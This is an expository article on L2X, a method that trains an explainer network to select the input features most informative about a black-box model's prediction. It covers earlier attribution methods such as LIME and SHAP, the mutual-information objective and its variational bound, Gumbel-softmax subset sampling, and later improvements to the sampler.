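# Learning to explain: training a network to select important input features by mutual information

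## Explaining one prediction by its input features, before 2018

Learning to explain is a machine learning approach that trains one neural network to identify the parts of an input that are most informative about another model's prediction. These parts may be words of a text, patches of an image or columns of a table. The approach belongs to the wider field of feature attribution, whose methods score each part of an input by how much it contributes to the output. Doctors can use such scores to check which symptoms a suggested diagnosis is based on, and developers can use them to discover that a model relies on patient ID numbers.

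*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the method L2X, prints a review whose writer found a film "unrealistic, boring and way too long". A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, labelled it negative. Explaining that prediction means finding the words that led to it. "Boring" is a reasonable guess, but it is based on how people read. The classifier labelled another review in the paper positive, although it calls Bollywood "just a parasite of Hollywood". A correct explanation of that label has to identify whatever misled the model, and a good human reading of the review may not help find it.

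A feature is a unit that an explanation can score, in this case a word. The classifier is a black-box model if whoever explains it uses only its inputs and outputs, submitting texts and recording the probabilities it returns. Many methods probe such a model by deleting features, and they record the deletions in a mask. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, the mask $z$ is a list of $d$ ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a feature and 0 replaces it with a neutral stand-in such as a blank token or a grey patch. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the masked input as $z \odot x + (1-z) \odot x'$, where $x'$ holds the stand-ins and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature.

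The choice of stand-in can change an explanation even when the model and the input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey explain the output of a model that multiplies two numbers, for the input (1, 1). Each number gets half the credit if the stand-in is (0, 0), but the second number gets all of it if the stand-in is (1, 0).

Ordinary feature selection produces one list of useful features for a whole data set, while instance-wise feature selection chooses a separate subset for each input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The word "Posting", which came from the message headers, occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. That word matters a great deal across the data set, but in a post without it, some other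 word has to account for the prediction.

### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

The explanations that took the least computation used derivatives. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to every pixel. If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far more complicated, but near any one image it is approximately a weighted sum, with the derivatives as weights. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes all of them.

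Gradients can't be used on a true black box, because computing them requires access to the inside of the model. They can also be close to zero for a feature that matters, because a score that has levelled off no longer responds to small changes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) cites tests in which many gradient-based importance estimates were often no better than random ones.

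LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside. To explain the verdict on a review, it deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each damaged copy and records the probability of "negative". It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to those records by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on the copy with mask $z$, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of words in $g$ keeps the explanation short. The coefficients that remain are the importance scores, and they hold only in the neighbourhood of this one review.

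Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows its scores from the theory of cooperative games. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over every possible order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

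$F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that equals 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it is included first and subtracts 3 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Cough also gets 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets a score of 0, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves that feature's contribution equal or larger.

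### Why each explanation costs so much

The Shapley formula sums over subsets of the features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. The film reviews that Chen and colleagues used average 231 words, and a review of that length has more than $10^{69}$ subsets. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's practical version, therefore uses only a sample of the subsets. It fits the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights that favour copies of the input that keep almost none or almost all of the features, because the effect of a single feature shows most clearly in these copies. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it uses every subset and approximates them when it uses a sample.

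Sampling makes the task feasible, but it still takes a lot of computation. Every damaged copy requires one evaluation of the model, and a regression on too few copies gives unreliable coefficients. One example in the LIME paper used 5,000 copies. The regression also describes only one input, so the whole procedure must be repeated for each new review. The problem remains with larger models. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) still puts Kernel SHAP at thousands of evaluations per input for models that combine images and text.

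Amortised explanation trains an explainer, a network that takes an input and gives every feature an importance weight. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once. Each new input then needs a single forward pass, meaning one run of the explainer from input to output. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) cites production risk systems, which need answers within milliseconds, as a setting where this speed matters. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measured a 187-fold speed-up over Kernel SHAP.

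A trained explainer adds a second source of error. LIME queries the model about the input being explained, whereas a trained explainer generalises from other inputs and may do so badly. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) warn in *Selective Explanations* that amortised explainers can give inaccurate scores and misleading explanations, and they propose a way to detect these cases.

### A network that selects and a network that predicts

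Nobody has a list of the words that mattered in each review, so an explainer can't be trained on correct answers. It can instead learn to copy the scores of a slow method, as Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' explainer does. An older solution, from research on text, is to have a second network predict from the selected words alone and to judge the selection by how good that prediction is.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a pair. Their "generator" takes in a whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw from those probabilities produces a mask. Their "encoder" receives the selected words and predicts the reviewer's rating. In the terms of later work the generator is the explainer and the encoder is the predictor. For a review $x$ with true rating $y$, a mask $z$ costs

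$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a penalty for every selected word. The third adds a penalty for every switch between selected and unselected text, so a phrase gets a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words. If the explainer selects four words from the middle of a review, they cause two switches as an unbroken phrase and eight as isolated words. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ in their main experiment, so the total penalty is $8\lambda_1$ for the phrase and $20\lambda_1$ for the isolated words.

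A yes-or-no choice has no derivative, and there are too many possible masks to sum over, so the training procedure samples. For each review it draws a few masks, computes the cost of each, and shifts the explainer's probabilities towards those with lower cost. The gradient used to update the explainer's parameters $\theta$ is the average of $\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\cdot \partial \log p(z \mid x)/\partial\theta$ over the sampled masks. The predictor learns from the same masks in the usual way. Because the two are trained jointly, the predictor adapts to the selections it receives, and the explainer adapts to what the predictor can use.

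Lei and colleagues tested their pair of networks on beer reviews, in which reviewers rate appearance, smell and palate separately. Annotators had marked which aspect each sentence discussed in a set of 994 reviews, but neither network was trained on these marks. When the networks predicted the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words they selected were in sentences about appearance. An attention model, which learns a weight for every word and takes the weighted average, reached 80.6%, and a linear classifier on words and word pairs reached 38.3%. All three methods selected 13% or 14% of the text. Scores for palate were lower, at 80.2% for the pair of networks and 65.3% for the attention model.

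The test counts any selected word in the right sentence as a success, even "the", so it is better evidence that the explainer finds the right passage than that it finds the decisive words. Lei and colleagues also had to remove some of the training data first, because ratings of different aspects correlate strongly (63.5% on average) and a model trained on the raw reviews could have predicted the smell rating from praise of the colour.

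A second experiment used no annotations of which parts of a text were relevant. The task was to find similar questions on a technical help forum, and annotated pairs of questions served as the answer key. The metric was mean average precision, which is higher when the true matches rank near the top. It was 53.0 with the full question texts and 54.6 with selections of about 12% of the words, so the discarded text was mostly noise for this task. It was 60.0 with the question titles, which people had written as summaries.

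### Selecting before predicting, or explaining afterwards

Lei and colleagues built a new model rather than explaining an existing one. Their model selects words before it predicts, and the unselected words never reach its predictor. Their method offers no such assurance for a classifier that a company already runs on full reviews, because that classifier has access to every word. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes rationale extraction and interpretability as separate research traditions. Researchers in rationale extraction design models that output a selection along with the label, and mainly want people to find the selection sensible. Those in interpretability start with a finished classifier and mainly want their explanations to be faithful to it.

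An explainer can be trained jointly with a predictor or trained to explain an existing one. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) compares its own method with one baseline of each kind. The first is Lei and colleagues' jointly trained explainer and predictor. For the second, the experimenters trained a predictor on full texts and froze it. They then trained two explainers, one for each class, to select the words that raised the frozen predictor's score for that class.

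Freezing the model keeps the explanation tied to that model, but a classifier trained on whole reviews then receives reviews with words missing. As Jethani and colleagues point out, nobody can predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. In 2018, L2X instead trained a new predictor to reproduce the finished model's outputs from the selected words.

### Measuring how much the selected words tell

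In all these designs, a good selection of features provides a lot of information about the output. Information theory defines this amount exactly, and the example of a biased coin is enough to show how.

Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Its entropy is the average uncertainty about a flip,

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which comes to 0.469 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.)

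Now suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities $q$ to the flips. The cross-entropy $H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y)$ is the forecaster's average penalty when the true probabilities are $p$. A forecast of 50% heads costs 1 bit per flip. A forecast of 10% heads, which is confident and wrong, costs 3.00 bits. The best possible forecast is the true 90%, and even that costs 0.469 bits, because the coin itself is uncertain. The excess over this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

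$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = H(p,q) - H(p).$$

It is 0.531 bits for the 50% forecast and 2.54 bits for the 10% forecast, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the truth.

Mutual information needs a second variable. Add another coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and let someone pick one of the two at random and flip it. An observer who does not know which coin it was faces even odds, or 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer who knows the coin faces 0.469 bits, whichever coin it was. The identity of the coin therefore removes 0.531 bits on average, and this reduction is the mutual information between the coin $X$ and the flip $Y$:

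$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right].$$

The right-hand form is a KL divergence between the true joint distribution of coin and flip and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

For the film review, the selected words correspond to the coin and the classifier's output to the flip. If half of all outputs are negative, words that leave a 90–10 guess provide 0.531 bits of information out of a possible 1, and no human has to judge whether the words look sensible. Cross-entropy connects this measure to training, because a predictor's cross-entropy falls as the words it receives carry more information about the output. Lei and colleagues used squared error because their ratings were numbers. For classification, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes negative cross-entropy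 as the usual measure of how informative a selection is. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier methods for extracting rationales as mainly maximising the mutual information between the selected text and the label. L2X made mutual information its stated objective and replaced the label with the black-box model's output.

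## Why choose features by mutual information

L2X selects a fixed number of features. For each input $x$, its explainer picks a subset $S$ of exactly $k$ features, and $x_S$ stands for their values. Chen and colleagues define the best explainer $\mathcal{E}$ as the one that solves

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\; I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{where } S\sim\mathcal{E}(X)\text{ and }|S|=k.$$

Here $X$ is an input drawn at random from the data, and $Y$ is an output drawn at random using the black-box model's probabilities for that input. If the sentiment classifier gives a film review a 90% chance of being negative, $Y$ is "negative" with probability 0.9. The notation $S\sim\mathcal{E}(X)$ means that the explainer may choose $S$ at random, with probabilities that depend on the input.

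The problem needs the limit $k$ because adding a feature to a fixed set can't, on average, reduce the information the set provides. Without a limit, selecting the whole review would always be at least as good as any other selection. Lei and colleagues instead used a penalty for each selected word, which let the number of words vary between reviews. Chen and colleagues let the user choose $k$, so the user has to judge how many words still make a readable explanation.

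L2X's objective does not use the true label. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) distinguish explaining the data, where $Y$ is the real outcome, from explaining the model, where $Y$ comes from the model. The literature often blends these two tasks. The classifier wrongly labelled the Bollywood review positive, so L2X's objective favours the words that make "positive" predictable, whereas an objective with the true label would favour those that make "negative" predictable. An explainer can also train on unlabelled reviews, because the objective doesn't need the true label.

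Mutual information was already a popular criterion in ordinary feature selection. It is zero only when two variables are independent, so it detects any kind of dependence, including kinds that a correlation coefficient misses. It also reflects how confident a prediction is. A 60–40 prediction and a 99–1 prediction give the same label, but words that support the second provide far more information.

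### A subset instead of a score for every feature

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. LIME and SHAP give one number per feature. L2X instead selects a subset of features that alone produces nearly the same model output as the full input.

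The difference matters most when features work in combination. For example, a model might take two independent fair bits and output 1 exactly when they differ. Knowing only one bit leaves the output at even odds, so each bit alone provides no information about it. Together they provide 1 bit of information, the maximum. With $k=2$, the objective selects this pair regardless of how many irrelevant features are present.

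An additive method has to divide the pair's effect between the two bits. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 0.5 when at most one bit is known and 0 when both are, so each bit has a Shapley value of −0.25. These values add up to the change from 0.5 to 0, but they would be the same for a model in which each bit independently lowered the output by 0.25. L2X does not assume additivity, which Chen and colleagues count among its main differences from earlier methods.

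Redundant features cause the opposite problem. If two columns of a table are always identical, the second adds no information to the first, and if only one can be selected, the objective has the same value for either. Shapley values instead split the credit equally between them. Covert and colleagues warn that selection methods tend to pick only one member of a group of correlated features, which may mislead users into thinking the others are irrelevant.

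Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, because it divides the model's whole output among the features. A subset of features is coarser and can change with the user's choice of $k$, but it is simpler. They cite a study in which users had more trouble understanding SHAP's visualisations than simpler explanations, and psychological research in which people were more satisfied with explanations that name fewer causes.

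### From an average over inputs to one input

Mutual information is an average over all inputs, whereas an explanation concerns a single input. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 connects the two using the value-only prediction $P_m(y\mid x_S)$, which is the probability of an output $y$ given only the values of the selected features. This is the model's average output over all inputs that share those values, weighted by how common each input is. Unlike LIME's damaged copies, it doesn't use stand-ins for the missing features.

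According to the theorem, an explainer solves the maximisation problem if, for each input, it picks

$$S^*(x)=\arg\min_{|S|=k}\;\mathbb{E}_m\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P_m(Y\mid x_S)}\;\Big|\;x\right].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_m[\,\cdot\mid x]$ is over the model's outputs for the full input $x$. Conversely, every optimal explainer picks such a subset for all inputs, except possibly for a set of inputs with probability zero.

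The quantity in brackets is the length of a message. Suppose a sender knows the model's output for a review, and a receiver has only the $k$ selected words. They agree on a code that gives shorter codewords to outputs that are more likely given those words. In an ideal code, an output with probability $q$ takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The best words make the message shortest on average.

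This expected code length is a cross-entropy, so it is the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence:

$$H\bigl(P_m(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_m(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_m(\cdot\mid x_S)\bigr).$$

Selecting features does not change the entropy of the model's output. The divergence measures how far the value-only prediction is from the output for the full input. The best subset is therefore the one from which the model's output can be recovered most closely, and a divergence of zero means that the other features add nothing. Covert and colleagues derive the same expression in their comparison of methods. For Jethani and colleagues, the goal of instance-wise feature selection is to find the smallest subset with zero divergence.

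The proof begins by rewriting the objective as

$$I(X_S;Y)=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 P_m(Y\mid X_S)\bigr].$$

$H(Y)$ depends only on the model and the data, so the explainer maximises mutual information by minimising the average code length. For any one input, an explainer that chooses at random gets an average of the code lengths of several subsets, which can't be lower than the shortest of them. It does at least as well by always picking the subset with the shortest code. The choice for one input doesn't constrain the choice for another, so picking the best subset for each input separately minimises the overall average.

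For the converse, suppose that an optimal explainer sometimes picks a worse subset for a group of inputs that has nonzero probability. Switching to the best subset for these inputs would shorten their codes and leave all other codes unchanged. This would raise the mutual information, which contradicts the assumption of optimality. If several subsets tie for best on an input, all are equally good.

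The proof ignores whatever a receiver could learn from the fact that the explainer chose $S$ by looking at $x$.

### A three-bit example

Puli and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. The input is three fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The output $Y$ equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c=1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c=0$. The explainer reads all three bits and may show only one.

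Consider a receiver who sees $a=1$. Half the time $c$ is 1, and then $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time $Y$ follows $b$, which the receiver can't see, so the odds are even. The value-only prediction is

$$P(Y=1\mid a=1)=0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.5=0.7.$$

By symmetry, $b=1$ also gives a probability of 0.7, and a value of 0 for either bit gives 0.3. The bit $c$ only determines which of the other two matters, so knowing $c$ alone leaves the probability at 0.5.

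For the input $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$, the full model gives $Y=1$ a probability of 0.9. The explainer has three options:

| Bit shown | Value-only probability of $Y=1$ | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1$ | 0.7 | 0.637 bits |
| $c=1$ | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| $b=0$ | 0.3 | 1.615 bits |

The first figure is $0.9\log_2(1/0.7)+0.1\log_2(1/0.3)$, and the others are calculated the same way. By the theorem, $a$ is the feature to select. Showing $b$ is worse than showing nothing, which would take 1 bit, because $b=0$ suggests the wrong output.

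Repeating this calculation for all eight inputs gives the average code length for any rule. An explainer that always shows whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters has a value-only code length of 0.637 bits. Ordinary feature selection must choose one bit for the whole data set. Its best choice is always to show $a$ (or always $b$), which averages 0.881 bits. If it shows $a$, three quarters of the inputs take 0.637 bits, and the quarter where $b$ matters and differs from $a$ takes 1.615. Always showing $c$ takes 1 bit.

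The best explainer uses $c$ to choose between $a$ and $b$ but never shows $c$. When $a$ and $b$ differ, only $c$ indicates which to select, but showing $c$ always takes 1 bit. Someone who receives the explanation "$a=1$" therefore learns the more useful value but not why it was more useful.

This happens because the explainer can show only one feature. With $k=2$, the best explainer shows $c$ and the bit that matters, and the code length falls to its minimum of 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 output. For the input in the table, showing $a$ and $b$ together would be worse than showing $a$ alone. They point to opposite outputs, so the odds return to even and the code takes 1 bit. When the same subset is used for every input, adding features never increases the average code length, but it can increase the code length for a particular input.

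The objective is far from a test of cause and effect, because a feature that has no effect on the output for a given input can tie with one that does. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1, the output follows $a$, and changing $b$ would make no difference. Yet showing $b$ gives the same value-only prediction and the same 0.637 bits as showing $a$, so either choice satisfies the theorem.

### Replacing the unknown probability with a predictor

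The value-only prediction takes one line of arithmetic for three bits, but it cannot be calculated in practice for film reviews. It is the model's average output over all reviews with the same words in the selected places, and a data set may contain only one such review. There are also too many subsets to compare, since a review of 231 words has about $10^{17}$ subsets of ten words, each with its own value-only prediction.

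Chen and colleagues replace the unknown probability with the output $Q(y\mid x_S)$ of a trained predictor. The replacement gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For a fixed subset $S$, multiplying and dividing by $Q$ inside the logarithm gives

$$\begin{aligned}
I(X_S;Y)&=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 P_m(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]\\
&=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 Q(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P_m(Y\mid X_S)}{Q(Y\mid X_S)}\right].
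\end{aligned}$$

The last term is the average KL divergence between the value-only prediction and the predictor's output. It can't be negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log_2\frac{Q}{P}\right]\le\log_2\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{Q}{P}\right]\le\log_2 1=0.$$

Dropping the last term therefore leaves

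$$I(X_S;Y)\;\ge\;H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 Q(Y\mid X_S)\bigr],$$

with equality exactly when the predictor's output matches the value-only prediction. The bound is called variational because it turns an unknown quantity into a search over functions, in this case over the predictors that a network can represent.

In the three-bit example, if the explainer always shows $a$, the true mutual information is $1-0.881=0.119$ bits. Suppose an overconfident predictor gives a probability of 0.9, instead of the correct 0.7, that $Y$ equals $a$. Its average code length is $0.7\log_2(1/0.9)+0.3\log_2(1/0.1)=1.103$ bits, so the bound is −0.103 bits, which is 0.222 bits below the true value. This gap is the KL divergence between a 70–30 and a 90–10 distribution. Training the predictor closes it without changing the selected features.

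Since $H(Y)$ is constant, L2X drops it and trains both networks to maximise what remains:

$$\max_{\mathcal{E},\,Q}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y P_m(y\mid X)\,\log Q(y\mid X_S)\right].$$

The objective is the negative of the average cross-entropy between the black-box model's output and the predictor's. The black-box model gives a probability for every class, so the sum over classes can use these probabilities directly, without sampling labels. The objective can rise because the predictor makes better use of the features it receives or because the explainer selects more informative ones.

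A rising value therefore doesn't prove that the selection is better, and a weak predictor can hide a good selection. Logistic regression, for example, can only pass a weighted sum of the bits through an S-shaped curve. For the earlier model that outputs 1 when two bits differ, it does best by predicting 50% every time. The pair of bits then scores no better than two irrelevant bits, although it completely determines the output. For this reason, Chen and colleagues ask for a "suitably rich family" of functions and use a neural network.

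A single network makes predictions for all subsets. Its input is as long as the original, with zeros replacing the unselected features. For text, zeros replace the list of numbers that represents each unselected word. This predictor is trained on such inputs, unlike a frozen classifier. Covert and colleagues note that zeros can still be ambiguous if zero is also a possible value of a feature. In the three-bit example, an input of three zeros doesn't indicate which bit the explainer selected. Covert and colleagues suggest using a stand-in value that never occurs in the data, or giving the predictor the mask as an additional input.

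Covert and colleagues also prove that a predictor with enough capacity and training learns the value-only prediction if the masks are independent of the inputs. L2X's explainer generates masks from the input, so this guarantee does not apply.

The bound removes the need to know $P_m(y\mid x_S)$, but the explainer still has to choose among an enormous number of feature subsets. L2X approximates that choice with a sampling procedure that gradients can pass through.

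## How L2X learned importance weights, and how it was tested

Each step of training a neural network computes how much the objective would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the objective. This procedure doesn't work for choosing ten words. Suppose an explainer gives each word of a film review a weight, and the predictor receives the ten words with the highest weights. Slightly raising the eleventh-highest weight doesn't change the selection, so the objective stays the same and the derivative is zero. If the eleventh word overtakes the tenth, the selection changes all at once and the objective jumps. The gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, so training can't use it to find which words should have higher weights.

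Random selection smooths out the jumps, because if the weights determine only each word's chance of selection, the average objective changes gradually as the weights change. There are too many subsets to compute this average exactly, so Lei and colleagues estimated its gradient from a few sampled masks. Later papers call this technique REINFORCE or the score-function estimator. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because each mask gets a single loss for all its words. A useless word gets a higher probability whenever it is sampled with useful ones, and it takes many samples to tell them apart. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of entries in the sampled vector.

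Chen and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax trick, which keeps the random selection but lets a separate gradient reach each weight. Multiplying every word by its weight, as attention models do, would avoid sampling, but the predictor would then receive a little of every word, so the explainer wouldn't really have selected anything.

### Random noise and a soft maximum

The explainer is a network $w_\theta$ that turns an input into $d$ weights, one per feature. A feature's weight $w_i$ determines its chance $p_i$ in a single draw:

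$$p_i=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}.$$

Adding Gumbel noise to each feature's weight and picking the feature with the largest sum selects a feature with exactly these chances. The noise for feature $i$ is $G_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each feature.

This works like a set of alarm clocks, one for each feature. Clock $i$ rings after a time $(-\log u_i)/e^{w_i}$. Here $-\log u_i$ is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and an average of 1, and dividing it by $e^{w_i}$ makes the clock run $e^{w_i}$ times as fast. With exponential waiting times, the chance that a clock rings first is proportional to its speed, so clock $i$ rings first with probability $p_i$. The sum $w_i+G_i$ is minus the logarithm of clock $i$'s ringing time, so the clock that rings first has the largest sum.

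All the randomness now comes from the numbers $u_i$, which don't depend on the explainer's parameters. Once they are fixed, picking the maximum is the only step without a useful derivative. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces it with a softmax:

$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(w_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_{j}\exp\{(w_j+G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

The entries of $C$ are positive and add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much they differ. When $\tau$ is near zero, the entry for the feature with the largest sum is close to 1, and as $\tau$ rises the entries become more similar. Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which low temperatures give nearly discrete selections but noisy gradients, while high temperatures give steadier gradients but spread the selection over many features. They usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. Chen and colleagues kept it at 0.1 in all their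 experiments.

Jang and colleagues tested Gumbel-softmax on a network that fills in the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With ten-way random choices inside the network, the test error was 59.0 nats with Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 with the score-function estimator.

One softmax vector stands for one selected feature, and L2X needs $k$. Chen and colleagues draw $k$ vectors $C^1,\dots,C^k$ with the same weights and fresh noise. For each feature they keep the largest entry:

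$$V_i=\max_{j} C_i^{\,j}.$$

The result $V$ is a soft mask, with entries between 0 and 1 instead of a strict yes or no. L2X multiplies it with the input feature by feature. For text, each entry multiplies a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network. With $Q_\alpha$ for the predictor and its parameters $\alpha$, and $\zeta$ for all the noise, the objective becomes

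$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\left[\sum_y P_m(y\mid X)\,\log Q_\alpha\bigl(y\mid V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X\bigr)\right].$$

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled inputs and record the black-box model's class probabilities for each.
2. Run the explainer to get a weight for every feature.
3. Draw $k$ sets of Gumbel noise for each input and add each set to the weights.
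4. Divide the sums by 0.1 and apply a softmax to each set.
5. Take the largest entry for each feature to form the soft mask.
6. Multiply the mask with the input, or with the word embeddings.
7. Run the predictor on the result and compute its cross-entropy with the recorded probabilities.
8. Compute the gradient of this cross-entropy and adjust the explainer and the predictor together.

The gradient passes back through the predictor and the mask to the explainer, but not through the black-box model, so the black-box model can be one that has no derivatives, such as a random forest.

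### One draw on a four-word sentence

Take the sentence "the plot was dull" with $k=2$, and suppose that the explainer gives the words weights of 0, 1, 0 and 2. Two sets of random numbers could produce the following mask:

| Word | Weight | Chance per draw | Weight plus noise, draw 1 | Softmax, draw 1 | Weight plus noise, draw 2 | Softmax, draw 2 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
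| plot | 1 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| was | 0 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| dull | 2 | 0.61 | 2.23 | 1.00 | 2.37 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

In the first draw, "dull" scores well above the other words and gets almost the whole share. In the second, "plot" scores only 0.133 higher than "dull". Dividing this gap by the temperature gives 1.33, so "plot" gets $e^{1.33}$, or about 3.8, times the share of "dull". The mask keeps the larger of each word's two entries, so the predictor receives the full embedding of "dull", 79% of the embedding of "plot" and almost nothing of the other two.

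This mask responds to small changes in the weights, unlike a hard choice. Raising the weight of "plot" by 0.01 raises its mask entry by about 0.0165. If the predictor would do better with less of "plot", the gradient lowers that weight. The same increase for "dull" changes its entry by less than 0.00001, because "dull" won the first draw by a wide margin. At a temperature of 0.1, most of the gradient comes from near-ties, so it is large in some draws and almost zero in others. At a temperature of 1, the second draw would give the four words shares of 0.02, 0.47, 0.09 and 0.41. Every weight would get a steadier gradient, but the predictor would train on a blend of words.

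### When the draws pick the same feature

The $k$ draws are independent, so they can pick the same feature more than once. In the example, both draws pick the same word 44% of the time, usually "dull", and the predictor then receives one word instead of two. With ten equal weights and $k=4$, the draws select about 3.4 distinct features on average, and all four differ only half the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme samples "at most" $k$ features, and chose it because it is easier to approximate with smooth functions.

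Draws still collide even when the explainer has identified the right words. If it splits all its weight equally among the ten best words of a review, ten draws yield only 6.5 different words on average. The predictor therefore trains mostly on fewer than the ten words in the final explanation.

Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, removed the collisions by adding noise to the weights only once and selecting the features with the $k$ largest sums, which are "plot" and "dull" in the second draw above. This method, Gumbel top-$k$, samples without replacement, so each feature is drawn from those not yet selected. The smooth version applies a softmax $k$ times and, after each round, lowers the scores of the features that have already received a share.

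Xie and Ermon changed only the sampler and repeated L2X's tests on film reviews. They measured how often a classifier gives the same label when it receives only the selected text as when it receives the full review. The score rose from 90.7% to 91.7% with ten words, and from 82.9% to 83.2% with one sentence. The second difference is small enough to be sampling error. They also show a review whose full text is "read the book forget the movie". L2X could select ten words but left out some of these six, and the classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. A ranking can't list the same word twice, so L2X probably filled the missing words' places with the blanks that pad short reviews to a fixed length.

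The difference was larger on beer reviews. In *SIMPLE*, Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022) trained explainers to select words that predict a reviewer's rating, and compared the selections with words that annotators had marked. Their sampler gives the predictor a hard subset of exactly $k$ words. For the gradient, it uses each word's exact probability of being in such a subset, computed by a short recursion. When the explainers selected ten words to predict the aroma rating, 47% of the words selected with this sampler had been marked, compared with 27% for L2X's sampler. Its squared prediction error was also a third of that with L2X's sampler. L2X's sampler had the higher percentage for one aspect, palate (50% against 45%), but its results varied widely between runs.

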